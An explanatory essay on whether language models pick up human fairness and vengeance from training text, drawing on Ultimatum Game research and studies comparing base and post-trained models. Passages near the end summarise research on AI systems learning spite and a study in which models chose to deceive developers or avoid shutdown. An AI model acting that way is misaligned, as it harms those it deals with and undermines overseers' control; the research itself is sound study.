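# Do language models inherit fairness and vengeance from human text?

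## What are fairness and vengeance dispositions, and why can they make a threat believable?

A fairness disposition is a stable tendency to offer other people a roughly equal share and to refuse offers of much less. A vengeance disposition is a stable tendency to harm someone who has behaved badly, or to stop cooperating with them. People act on both even when this costs them money and brings no later gain. For more than forty years, researchers have used simple games that pay real money to measure how far people will go. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from vast amounts of text written by people with these dispositions. Researchers have not settled whether the models pick up the dispositions along with the language, and many of the experiments on this question reuse games that economists designed for people.

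### The Ultimatum Game

The best known of these is the Ultimatum Game, which Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze first tested in the laboratory in 1982. Two strangers have $10 to divide. One, the proposer, suggests a split, such as $7 for himself and $3 for the other, the responder. If the responder accepts, each gets the proposed amount, but if she rejects the offer, both get nothing. They play once, and neither learns who the other is.

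Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, starting with the last decision and working towards the first. The responder decides last. If she cares only about her own payoff, she accepts an offer of $1, because rejecting it would leave her with nothing. She accepts an offer of one cent for the same reason. If the proposer also cares only about money, and knows that she does, he offers one cent and keeps $9.99.

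Suppose the responder announces beforehand that she will reject anything under $4. If the proposer believes her, his best reply is to offer $4, and she never has to carry out the threat. Neither player could gain by changing plans alone, so the two plans are a Nash equilibrium. But if he ignores the announcement and offers $1, she must choose between $1 and nothing, and a payoff-maximiser takes the dollar. Her strategy is therefore not subgame perfect, because subgame perfection requires a strategy to be in the player's interest at every point of the game, including after a threat has failed. Under subgame perfection, the proposer keeps nearly everything and the responder accepts any amount above zero (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026, *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*).

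### What people do

People do not play this way. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen pooled 75 results from 37 papers in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (2004) and found that proposers offer 40% of the sum on average and responders reject 16% of offers. A later meta-analysis, *Social preferences across different populations*, included 96 results, all from standard anonymous games with real money, and found a mean offer of 42.6%.

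The 16% rejection rate is an average over all the offers proposers made, most of which were decent. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues report in *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001) that responders in industrial societies reject offers below 20% of the total about 40 to 60% of the time. Confusion doesn't seem to explain these rejections. In interviews, people who turned down money typically say that they had aims other than the largest payoff, not that they made a mistake.

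A cleaner measure is to ask the responder which offers she would accept before she hears the actual one, and to hold her to her answer. The lowest offer she would accept is her minimum acceptable share. *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (Henrich, McElreath and colleagues, 2006), a study of 1,762 adults from 15 populations, used this method with a day's local wage at stake. Overall, 56.5% of responders rejected an offer of 10%. In every population, rejections became rarer as the offer rose towards half.

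People seem to reject low offers in the ultimatum game even when the stakes are high. Cameron (1995), in *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game*, tested this in Indonesia with sums of up to three times an average participant's monthly spending. Responders seemed just as willing to reject a given percentage as they were at low stakes. Stake size also has almost no effect on what proposers offer, and *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) put the effect at 0.02 standard deviations.

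Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues tested larger sums in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011). In villages in Northeast India, they raised the stake a thousandfold, from 20 rupees to 20,000, and encouraged proposers to make low offers, because responders rarely reject high ones. This time rejections did fall, almost to zero at the highest stake. A blog summary of the paper, *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), reports one rejection in 24 at that stake, which was about a year's income, but more than a quarter of offers rejected at the next stake down, about a month's income. Twenty-four decisions are not many, but it seems that enough money can overcome the disposition to reject low offers.

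Differences between societies are at least as large. The 2001 study took the game to 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, and the mean offer ran from 26% in one group to 58% in another. These five groups give an idea of the range:

| Group | Mean offer | Offers rejected | Offers of 20% or less rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26% | 1 of 21 | 1 of 10 |
| Tsimané (Bolivia) | 37% | 0 of 70 | 0 of 5 |
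| Gnau (Papua New Guinea) | 38% | 10 of 25 | 3 of 6 |
| Hadza, big camp (Tanzania) | 40% | 5 of 26 | 4 of 5 |
| Aché (Paraguay) | 51% | 0 of 51 | 0 of 8 |

The counts are small, but they fit what ethnographers report about daily life. Aché hunters leave their catch at the edge of the camp for others to share out, and nearly all Aché proposers offered more than 40%, although nobody punished low offers. Many Hadza hunters share meat because they fear gossip and ostracism, and in the game Hadza proposers offered less and responders often rejected offers. The Gnau and their neighbours the Au rejected offers above half about as often as low ones. In their part of New Guinea, a large unsolicited gift puts the receiver in debt and in a lower position. Henrich and colleagues suggest that players matched the unfamiliar game to the most similar situation they knew, then did what was proper in that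 situation. Two features of a group's economy, the gains from working together and the reliance on markets, explained 68% of the variance in average offers between groups. A player's own sex, age and wealth did not significantly predict the offer.

The 2006 study found the same spread among responders. In five populations, fewer than 15% would reject a 10% offer, while in four others more than 60% would. All of these later samples showed some willingness to reject offers, but there is no single human rejection rate, so a language model's rate can only be compared with those of particular populations.

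### Punishment, retaliation and grudges

A responder who turns down $2 out of $10 gives up $2 to take $8 away from the proposer. This is costly punishment, which means giving up some of one's own payoff to reduce the payoff of someone who behaved badly.

Third-party punishment is costly punishment by an observer whom the bad behaviour did not harm. In the 2006 study's example, the first player has $100, gives $10 to a second player and keeps $90. An observer with $50 can spend $10 to take $30 from the first player. If he does, the first player ends with $60, the second with $10 and the observer with $40. The observer gains nothing and will never meet either player. Yet when the first player gave nothing, about two-thirds of observers paid to punish. In two Kenyan farming populations, the Maragoli and the Gusii, more than 90% did, compared with only about 28% among the Hadza and the Tsimane.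 Such punishment also occurs outside experiments. Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues, in *Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology*, coded ethnographic texts from 60 largely nonindustrial societies and found punishment by third parties in about 94% of them, though they count relatives and formal institutions as third parties.

The remaining terms apply to repeated interactions. Retaliation means harming a player, or ceasing to cooperate with them, because that player defected (took the benefit of cooperation without returning it) or was unfair. For example, if two neighbours lend each other tools and one refuses a request, the other might retaliate by refusing the next one. A grudge is retaliation that continues after the other player has returned to cooperation. The second neighbour holds a grudge if he still refuses to lend his ladder after the first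 has been lending again for months.

Retaliation alone is weak evidence of a vengeful disposition. A neighbour who cares only about access to tools may well retaliate once by refusing to lend, so that the other neighbour learns to lend. The anonymous one-shot game removes that motive, so rejecting an offer there is stronger evidence. A grudge is harder to explain as teaching, because it continues after the other neighbour has learned to lend, and the person holding it keeps losing access to the other's tools.

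### A formula for the rejection threshold

In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a simple way to write down a preference for fairness. Set the whole sum at 1 and let *s* be the share that the proposer offers. He keeps 1 − *s*. If *s* is below one half, the responder is behind by (1 − *s*) − *s*, or 1 − 2*s*, and her utility from accepting is

U = s − a(1 − 2s)

The first term is her money. The second is the gap, multiplied by a number *a* that measures how much she dislikes being behind; for a pure payoff-maximiser *a* is zero. If she rejects, both players have nothing, so she has no money but is not behind either, and her utility is 0. She therefore rejects whenever s − a(1 − 2s) is less than 0. Multiplying out gives s + 2as < a, so the share at which she is indifferent is

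s = a / (1 + 2a)

For *a* = 0.5 this is 0.5/2, or 25%. For *a* = 1 it is 1/3, about 33%, and for *a* = 2 it is 2/5, or 40%. Out of $10, these three responders want at least $2.50, $3.33 and $4.

The threshold approaches one half as *a* grows but never passes it, so a dislike of being behind cannot explain why the Gnau and the Au rejected offers of more than half. The threshold is also a share of the total, so the formula predicts the same percentage for $10 as for a year's income. That matches Cameron's results from Indonesia but not the results at the highest stake in India. The formula also leaves out blame. A responder who only dislikes being behind would reject a lopsided split even if a coin toss had produced it, while a vengeful responder would reject it only if there were someone to punish. Both motives lead to the same rejection in the Ultimatum Game, so counting rejections cannot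 distinguish them.

### Why a known rejecter gets a better offer

With *a* = 1, an offer of 20% gives the responder a utility of 0.2 − 0.6, or −0.4, and rejection gives her 0, so she prefers to reject. Her threat to reject, which would be empty from a payoff-maximiser, is now believable because she will want to carry it out when the time comes. It even satisfies subgame perfection under her own preferences, although carrying it out still loses her $2.

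Now suppose the proposer cares only about money and knows the responder's disposition. He offers her $3.34 because he then keeps $6.66, whereas if he offered $2 he would end up with nothing. A payoff-maximising responder would have received a cent. She gets more because she is willing to lose money, and she doesn't have to lose any because he avoids making an offer she would refuse. This kind of disposition is a commitment, meaning that it makes a player carry out a threat or promise even when doing so is no longer in their financial interest. Some theorists think anger works the same way.

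The threat works only if the proposer believes it. If he thinks the responder will simply maximise her payoff, he offers a cent, she rejects it, and neither gets anything. In an anonymous experiment he knows nothing about her, so he has to rely on what he expects of responders in general. A responder who rejects a low offer there gives up money to maintain a reputation that all responders share.

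Proposers seem to respond to the threat of rejection. In the dictator game the second player cannot reject the offer, so the gap between dictator and Ultimatum Game offers shows how much fear of rejection raises them. *Social preferences across different populations* estimates the mean dictator offer at 30.6%, 12 percentage points below the ultimatum offer. The gap is about 18 points in the most economically developed countries and about 6 in the least developed, where it is not statistically significant. The 2006 field study also calculated which offer would have earned a proposer the most, given local rejection rates. The most profitable offer was 10% of the sum, the smallest allowed above zero, in eight populations and 50% in two populations with strong punishment.

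### Where such dispositions come from

Researchers usually explain these tendencies in people by some mixture of evolution, culture and learning. The immediate cause is often a feeling, such as the impulse many responders have to hurt a proposer who makes a low offer. Henrich and colleagues trace this feeling to genes and cultural practices that evolved together. In the models they draw on, cooperation among people who are not kin can last, even without reputations or repeat meetings, if those who cooperate also sacrifice something to punish those who do not. Their data fit these models at least loosely, since populations that punished more also gave more in the dictator game. Garfield and colleagues report that punishment by victims is commonly explained as deterrence, because the victim's anger makes exploitation less worthwhile. Culture and upbringing also influence punishment in children.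 ASU News' *A universal human psychological response* (2020) describes an experiment with children aged 4 to 14 in six societies, in which third-party punishment developed in similar ways and social norms influenced it. People may also learn these tendencies from their own results. Lahkar and Mahanta (2025) apply evolutionary game theory to the Ultimatum Game with a rule under which players favour the strategy that has earned them the most in their experience.

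A language model has no such history of play. It has no ancestors who went hungry because they tolerated cheats, and it did not grow up among people who would scold it for taking too much. If it rejects a low offer, the explanation must lie in how its developers made it.

Developers make a chatbot in stages. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. In pretraining, developers run the model over a vast amount of mostly human writing and adjust its internal numbers so that the token which actually comes next gets a higher probability. This produces a base model, which can continue any text plausibly but has no settled habit of answering questions. Araujo and Uhlig note that these models can produce toxic text, and that developers train them further to be helpful and safe. All training after pretraining is called post-training.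 It includes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns from examples of desired answers; preference optimisation, which raises the probability of answers preferred by people or by a second model trained on their judgements; and reinforcement learning more generally, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores highly. Some developers also use post-training to make reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Post-training also gives the model a persona, the character it answers as, which is usually a polite assistant. A prompt can replace that persona with another, such as a ruthless trader or a 40-year-old farmer. When a chatbot refuses an offer of $1 out of $10, the refusal may therefore come from the human text, the later training, or the character it has been asked to play.

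## How could learning to predict human text produce such dispositions?

Pretraining rewards a model only for predicting the next word. Suppose a man in a novel has ten coins, pushes one across the table to a woman and waits for her to thank him. She is more likely to push the coin back than to thank him, and a model that rates the two as equally likely will predict such passages badly. Human writing contains a great many people who have been insulted, cheated or lowballed, and a model can't predict that writing well without learning how such people tend to react.

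### From a prediction to a move

Suppose that in a share *q* of passages like this one the wronged person refuses the money, and that the model gives refusal a probability *p*. The average penalty in training is

L = −[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)]

This is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so if 70% of such people refuse, the best prediction is 70%. The formula has no term for money, so the model's score doesn't depend on how much the woman in the story ends up with.

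When a researcher has a model play the Ultimatum Game, the prompt describes an offer, and the researcher's software takes the model's next word, "accept" or "reject", as its move. The model's prediction of what somebody would do becomes its own action, although no payoff ever rewarded it for refusing. How often it refuses also depends on how the researcher sets the software to pick the word. Suppose the model gives "reject" a probability of 70%. If the software draws words in proportion to their probabilities, the model refuses 70% of the time. If it always takes the most probable word, the model refuses every time. A common setting in between, a "temperature" of 0.7, produces about 77% refusals.

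### Which character is answering

Different people react differently to a low offer, and a prompt contains clues about who is speaking. We can write the chance of rejection as a mixture over characters:

P(reject | context) = Σ_c P(c | context) × P(reject | c, offer)

Here *c* is a character, P(c | context) is the weight the model gives that character in a given context, and P(reject | c, offer) is how often that character would refuse the offer. The formula is an idealisation, since nobody has found a neat list of characters inside a model.

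A model might have learned that a proud villager offered $2 out of $10 refuses 90% of the time, while a trader refuses 5% of the time. In a story about a family feud, it might give the villager a weight of 0.8 and the trader 0.2. The chance of refusal is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 73%. In a log of commodity trades, weights of 0.1 and 0.9 would give 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 13.5%. The model refuses more than five times as often in the story, even though the offer and what it has learned about the two characters are the same.

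The same arithmetic can produce something that looks like a grudge, because a model's own answers become part of the context for its next prediction. Suppose the model happens to refuse $2 in the trading log. The villager accounted for 9 of the 13.5 percentage points in the chance of refusal, so a good predictor now raises his weight from 0.1 to 9/13.5, or about 0.67. The chance of refusing a second offer of $2 becomes 0.67 × 0.9 + 0.33 × 0.05, or about 62%, up from 13.5% for the first offer of the same amount.

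Experiments confirm that a model's choices depend heavily on the character it plays. Marginal Revolution's *Behavioral Economics and ChatGPT* (2023) reports a study in which researchers asked GPT-4 to play the dictator game as 148 literary characters. It made selfish choices 41% of the time when playing characters from the 17th century and 21% of the time when playing characters from the 21st. A single sentence describing the model's character can have an even larger effect. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, gave gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, a task in which another player makes a costly request, sometimes after doing the model a favour. The model always agreed when the prompt described it as warm and cooperative, and almost never agreed when the prompt described it as sceptical and independent-minded. The favour made no difference in either case. Bose cautions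 that such sentences may simply work as instructions.

### Three claims about retaliation

Three claims about a model and retaliation are easily confused. The first is that the model can predict how people retaliate, meaning that P(reject | c, offer) in the formula is accurate for vengeful characters. The second is that it can produce a character who retaliates, meaning that some prompt will push that character's weight close to 1. The third and strongest is that it retaliates by default, when the prompt contains only the rules of the game and no story or persona.

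Pretraining on enough human text almost inevitably teaches a model about vengeance, and getting it to play a vengeful character takes little more than a suitable prompt. Neither means that the model will retaliate by default. A pacifist can study blood feuds, and an actor can play an avenger, without being vengeful.

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found a gap of this kind between what a model can imitate and what it does by default in choices about risk. They worked mainly with Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model. Without an emotional prompt, it chose between a sure sum and a gamble almost exactly by expected value, but when the prompt asked it to be afraid, it never gambled. In the Ultimatum Game, sadness and disgust made rejections more common, as they do in people, though Tak and colleagues note that this may reflect how well the training data cover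 the game.

In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton argue that training on human data could even give a system a lasting preference for doing harm. They write for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on conflict between AI systems. They define spite as an intrinsic motivation to frustrate what others want, at least under some conditions, and vengefulness as spite towards those who seem to have done wrong. Punishing someone purely to change their future behaviour doesn't count as spite.

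They describe four ways in which training could produce spite: spite might pay off as a commitment, harming rivals might raise a system's score in competitive training, training might generalise badly, or the system might learn spite by imitation. If developers train a system to copy a person who often retaliates without benefiting from it, a disposition to harm offenders will help the system score well. Their example involves demonstrations by one person, but pretraining also rewards imitating millions of people.

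The argument is plausible, but Macé and colleagues offer no experiment to support it, and it needs an extra step, because a model can predict vengeful people well by tracking which character is speaking, without having any desires of its own. If they are right, the model may also copy the excesses of human revenge. They cite a review that found people often take revenge in ways that make no sense as deterrence. They suggest filtering the data used for imitation and telling human demonstrators which behaviour to avoid. They also want AI systems to be able to punish uncooperative behaviour sometimes, so developers would need a test that separates spite from useful punishment.

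### Recall of published experiments

A model that rejects a low offer may have learned to do so from people in general or from papers about the Ultimatum Game. Araujo and Uhlig suggest that models may reject low offers because human text dominates their training data, which fits both explanations. In the second, sometimes called the "parrot" reading, the model recognises a famous experiment and reproduces its result. Researchers can test for this by disguising the experiment, or by changing the payoffs so that reproducing the published result no longer pays.

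Bose ran classic psychology experiments on language models with and without naming the experiment in the prompt, and with either the textbook materials or invented ones. In the Asch experiment, people often go along with a group that gives a plainly wrong answer about the length of a line. gpt-oss-120B never went along with the group when the prompt left the experiment unnamed, but it did so 83.3% of the time when the prompt named it. With invented materials, it still did so 39.2% of the time when the experiment was named. Two Llama models stayed near zero either way. Because gpt-oss-120B conformed only when the prompt named the experiment, the 83.3% figure alone would mislead a reader into concluding that the model gives in to social pressure.

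However, an effect doesn't always appear in a model just because it is well known. Textbooks widely cover the "sunk cost" effect, people's tendency to continue a failing project because they have already spent money on it, but gpt-oss-120B showed almost none of it in any condition. Bose's benchmark doesn't include the Ultimatum Game, so we can't use it to measure how much naming matters there.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve small open models on two versions of the Ultimatum Game, with offers of between 10 and 50 points out of 100. In the standard version, a model that refused an offer got nothing. In the other, it got 40 points, so it did better by refusing any offer below 40. A model that merely repeats the human habit of rejecting offers below about a third would still accept 33 or 37 points in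 the second version, and end up with fewer points than if it had refused.

Only R1-Distill, a 7-billion-parameter model and the only reasoning model in the group, set its cut-off correctly. It refused offers of 10 to 37 points more than 95% of the time and accepted 40 and above. Qwen3-14B raised its cut-off only from 25 to 33 points, while Qwen2.5-14B lowered its cut-off from 33 to 10. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, even 10 points when refusing would have earned it 40. Qwen1.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B refused nearly everything in the ordinary game. The models behaved so differently that an average rejection rate across them would mean very little.

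Bin Tareaf's clearest case of a memorised boundary is Qwen3-32B, which refused offers up to 30 points in the altered game but accepted 33 and 37. But Qwen3-32B had no cut-off in the ordinary game, where recall should be strongest because researchers have published on it for decades. The test also can't separate recall of experiments from a habit learned from stories about proud people, because in either case the model would not adjust to the new payoffs. When Bin Tareaf asked the models whether they recognised the games, their answers did not predict how they played.

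R1-Distill's result is no evidence of fairness either. The model accepted 45 points out of 100 when refusing would have given it 40 and the proposer nothing, as a payoff-maximiser would. The responder from the previous section, who dislikes being behind with *a* = 1, should refuse this offer if she doesn't mind being ahead, because she values accepting at 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35 and refusing at 0.40.

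### Polite assistants and dramatic writing

Models may also acquire these dispositions in post-training. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tested open models, including Phi 4, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2, in dictator-style games and found that most favoured an equal split. The models' estimated inequality aversion was higher than is typical of people. The researchers suggest that models learn in post-training which answers people approve of, and so give up money to produce answers that look fair. When the researchers disguised the economic setting, for instance by presenting the choice as a currency exchange, the models kept more for themselves. This is consistent with a learned habit of looking fair, but it could also reflect recall, since the models' written reasoning often referred to known games and results.

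Politeness explains generous offers better than it explains refusals. An assistant that has learned to be agreeable should share equally as a proposer, but as a responder it might well accept a bad offer. The most direct check is to test the base model, because any habit it already has can't have come from post-training.

Human writing may also be a poor record of what people do, so even a model that copies it faithfully may not reflect how people behave. As an invented example, suppose people retaliate against 5 of every 100 slights, and writers record half of the retaliations but only 1% of the slights that people let pass. For every 100 slights, the written record would then contain 2.5 that led to retaliation and 0.95 that did not. Retaliation would follow 72% of the recorded slights but only 5% of all slights. A bias in this direction is plausible because feuds make better stories than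 slights that people let pass.

*Chronologic* (2026), a study of how well models can represent writers of the past, also notes that the written record is a biased sample of past behaviour, and that a model of texts may not be a model of the minds that produced them. To measure the bias, researchers could count how often wronged characters retaliate in a corpus, then check whether a model's predictions are closer to that rate or to the rate at which people retaliate in experiments.

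### Other languages and older books

If models pick up dispositions from text, then text from different places and times should produce different dispositions. The easiest way to check is to change the language of the prompt. *The Language of Bargaining* (2026) had models bargain in an Ultimatum Game in several languages and found that offers and acceptance rates varied with the language. First offers were lowest in Punjabi, averaging 37.4 to 41.1 across versions of the prompt, compared with 41.4 to 46.4 in the other languages. Writing the persona instruction in the native script changed little, so the language of the bargaining seems to matter more.

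These differences are weak evidence that models inherit local norms. Models are usually trained on far less Punjabi than English, and they may play differently in a language they handle less well. The differences would be stronger evidence if they matched those between human speakers of the same languages in the same game. A translated prompt may also present the game differently. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) also found that cooperation varied by language, but the wording of its templates could explain this too, so it does not claim a linguistic or cultural cause.

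Models trained only on old texts allow a better test. Güth and his colleagues first ran the Ultimatum Game in 1982, so a model whose training text stops decades earlier can't be repeating their results. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford built one such model, the 13-billion-parameter talkie, from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law published before 1931 (The Decoder, *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*). *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes another, TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and a cut-off in 1913.

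talkie also has a modern twin. As talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* explains, the twin has the same architecture and used the same amount of computation in training, so the main difference between the two is the text. If both refused low offers at similar rates, recall of published experiments could hardly be the main reason. The base versions would suit this test best. The developers of talkie made its chat version partly from old etiquette manuals and then trained it further with another language model as judge, which could bring in modern habits. Nobody seems to have tested talkie on fairness or revenge yet.

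### Changing the training text

The strongest evidence that pretraining text affects later behaviour comes from an experiment on AI misalignment rather than fairness or vengeance. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios and asked whether, as an AI assistant, it would take an acceptable action or a "misaligned" one, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown.

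The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered scenarios like those in the first column but none of those in the second.

| Training text | Scenarios like those in the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
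| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Each question had two answers, so random guessing would give about 50%. The rise from 45% to 51% is therefore small. The fall to 9% is large, and it carried over to the other scenarios, while the rise did not. The benefit of the good examples also persisted after identical SFT and preference optimisation. With a prompt telling the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples then chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained with bad examples also behaved better than the ordinary one after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to correct.

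The added documents changed how one character in the mixture, the AI assistant, tends to act. Stories of human revenge might have no effect on that character, because the model could learn that people take revenge but assistants don't. Answering multiple-choice questions about shutdown is also very different from turning down money.

No study seems to have varied the amount of revenge or fair dealing in pretraining text and then had the models bargain. Such an experiment could follow the same plan, training one model on extra stories in which wronged people retaliate and another on extra stories in which they let it go. Removing revenge from the data would be harder than adding it. Tice and colleagues' filter for AI discussion, which flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, could work from a list of terms. Revenge and fairness appear in novels, court reports, sports pages and family quarrels,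 often without either word, so a filter that caught them would also remove much of the other text from which a model learns about people.

Researchers could trace a particular output back to the documents that made it more likely, without retraining the model. If a model refuses $2 out of $10, for example, they could check whether the documents that most influenced the refusal are economics papers, novels or examples from post-training. They would need the model's training data, which is public for OLMo 2 but private for most companies' models.

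## Do models carry human patterns of rejection and retaliation before post-training?

Habits that come from pretraining alone should appear in base models, but most of the evidence about these models is indirect. Researchers take the record of a game that a person played, cut it off just before one of the person's decisions, and measure the probability the model assigns to what the person did next. They then repeat this with the post-trained version of the same model. If the base model predicts rejection and retaliation better, it has probably learned something about them that post-training obscures.

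### Predicting 10,050 human decisions

In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 pairs of open models in this way. Each pair has a base model and a post-trained version from the same developer. The models come from families including Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo, and range from about 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters.

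The human decisions come from four groups of games, all with several rounds. In the bargaining game, Alice and Bob take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects. The money loses value every round, and if they run out of rounds, both get nothing. In the persuasion game, a seller describes a new product in each of 20 rounds, and a buyer decides whether to buy it. In the negotiation game, a buyer and a seller haggle over a price, and whoever is responding to an offer can also leave to deal with someone else.

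The last group has two classic games that people played ten times in a row. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one.

For each decision, the prompt contains the rules, the person's role and everything that has happened so far. It ends with an unfinished line of code that the next word has to complete with a decision. The researchers read off the model's probability for each possible decision and rescale these so that they sum to 1. With two options this gives

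P(accept) = p(accept) / [p(accept) + p(reject)]

If a model gives "accept" 0.54, "reject" 0.36 and other words 0.10, its acceptance probability is 0.54/0.90, or 60%. The researchers then correlated these probabilities with people's decisions, counting an acceptance as 1 and a rejection as 0. The model with the higher correlation won the comparison. The researchers excluded a pair if either model gave too little probability to the permitted answers, or if both predicted people badly. That left 235 of 480 possible comparisons, and base models won 213.

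| Games | Human decisions | Base model predicted better | Post-trained model predicted better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 1,788 | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 3,180 | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 1,182 | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and Battle of the Sexes | 3,900 | 81 | 13 |

The prompt format doesn't explain the result. Shapira and colleagues gave base models plain text and post-trained models their usual chat format, but base models still won about five times as often as post-trained ones when both got the same format, whether plain text or chat. They also tried ten versions of the prompt on bargaining and negotiation, including some that told the model to be selfish, emotional or fair. Base models won 959 of those 1,003 comparisons. The gap was wider among larger models. In bargaining, the typical difference in correlation was 0.22 for models below 3 billion parameters and 0.36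 for those with 14 billion or more.

Shapira and colleagues think post-training steers models towards behaviour that people approve of. People in long games often do things that nobody would recommend, such as bluffing or retaliating, and a model that leans towards approved behaviour will underestimate how often they do.

### The first round and the later ones

The post-trained models, though, won the first round of the bargaining game by 61 comparisons to 32 and had a small lead in the first round of negotiation and persuasion. From the second round on, base models won the bargaining game by 82 to 4 and negotiation by 56 to 1.

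The result was similar on 2,416 one-round games in which two players each choose between two moves. Post-trained models won 57 comparisons and base models won 14. Post-trained models also predicted choices between gambles better, winning 62 comparisons to 28. If post-training had simply damaged the models, they should have done worse on every test.

In the one-shot games, people's choices were fairly close to what game theory recommends (a correlation of 0.62). Post-trained models' predictions were closer to the theory than base models' predictions (0.41 against 0.28). Leaning towards the theory seems to help models predict people's choices when people roughly follow it.

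The Ultimatum Game, a test of fairness, has one offer and one answer. The closest match in these data is the first round of bargaining, where post-trained models predicted behaviour better. The study therefore gives little reason to think that base models are better at predicting which offers people find insulting. Base models do better at predicting behaviour that depends on earlier rounds, which includes retaliation and grudges but also much else.

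For instance, from the second round on, the prompt often contains the person's earlier decisions. Someone who has turned down three offers will probably turn down a fourth, and pretraining teaches a base model to continue patterns in text. The model could predict the fourth refusal from the first three without having learned anything about revenge. Shapira and colleagues leave open which features of long games give base models their advantage.

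In the persuasion game, base models won 14.5 times as often as post-trained ones when the seller knew the product's quality, and so could lie about it, but only 2.3 times as often when the seller didn't know. Base models may be better at predicting how buyers react to a dishonest seller, but a buyer who stops buying from a liar may only be protecting his money. A better test would check whether the base models' advantage is largest in rounds that follow a defection or an insulting offer.

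### Predicting a refusal and making one

A model that predicts retaliation well does not necessarily retaliate itself. Shapira and colleagues also point out that the choices of a player who follows game theory perfectly would poorly predict what people do.

A base model's moves in a game would come from the same probabilities that Shapira and colleagues measured for its predictions of human moves. Their figures therefore approximate what each base model would do if it took over from the person mid-game.

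But a base model's predictions could correlate better with people's decisions than those of the model it is compared with, and the base model could still hardly ever refuse an offer. Suppose people accept 80% of decent offers and 20% of poor ones. One model gives acceptance a probability of 0.80 for decent offers and 0.20 for poor ones. Another gives 0.95 and 0.85. Both models' predictions correlate equally well with people's decisions, because correlation measures only whether the predictions rise and fall with the decisions, not whether they are at the right level. If the software always picks the more probable word, the first model rejects every poor offer and the second accepts everything. If the software draws words in proportion to their probabilities, the first model rejects 80% of poor offers and the second only 15%.

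The model also takes over the game after a person has played the earlier rounds. By the sixth round of a Prisoner's Dilemma, that person may have defected twice and provoked the other player into defecting too. A model that had played from the beginning might have cooperated throughout and never reached that point.

The people in these games played against language models. In the bargaining, persuasion and negotiation games, the models had ordinary names such as Alice, and participants weren't told that they were playing a machine. In the two repeated classic games, participants played against GPT-4 and knew that their opponent might be a machine. The decisions are still human, but language models may make politer or more regular offers than people do, and so give less cause for retaliation. Participants who suspected that they were playing a machine may also have taken a bad offer less personally.

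### Rejecting an offer to get a better one

In the bargaining game, a player may reject an offer for reasons unrelated to fairness. Suppose Alice and Bob have $100 and two rounds, and the money loses a fifth of its value after the first. Alice offers Bob $30. If he rejects it, he makes the proposal in the second round. A payoff-maximising Alice would then accept even a tiny share, so Bob could keep nearly the whole sum, worth about $80 in first-round money. Even if he cares only about money, he should therefore reject $30, or even $70.

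Refusing a $30 offer in the Ultimatum Game costs the responder $30. A multi-round bargaining game becomes an Ultimatum Game only in its last round, when no further offer can follow. Shapira and colleagues compare the first round with all later rounds combined, so their comparison doesn't isolate the last round.

Negotiation has a similar problem. A buyer who rejects a price usually hopes for a lower one. But a buyer who walks away from a profitable price to take a deal with somebody else that brings no profit gives up money, and may do so out of anger. The second decision would be more relevant here, but the researchers counted both as a failure to accept when they calculated their correlations.

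Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is also hard to interpret. A player who defects after the other has defected may be retaliating, but defection also earns more than cooperation in any single round. A player who keeps defecting after the other has resumed cooperating may be holding a grudge or just taking advantage. A model can learn to predict these moves without distinguishing between the motives.

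### Human-likeness across many experiments

A much broader study, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), also found that base models predict people slightly better than post-trained models do. The researchers assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of behavioural experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. Each transcript covers one person's whole session, including the instructions and every choice. The researchers tested base and post-trained models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families on transcripts they had set aside.

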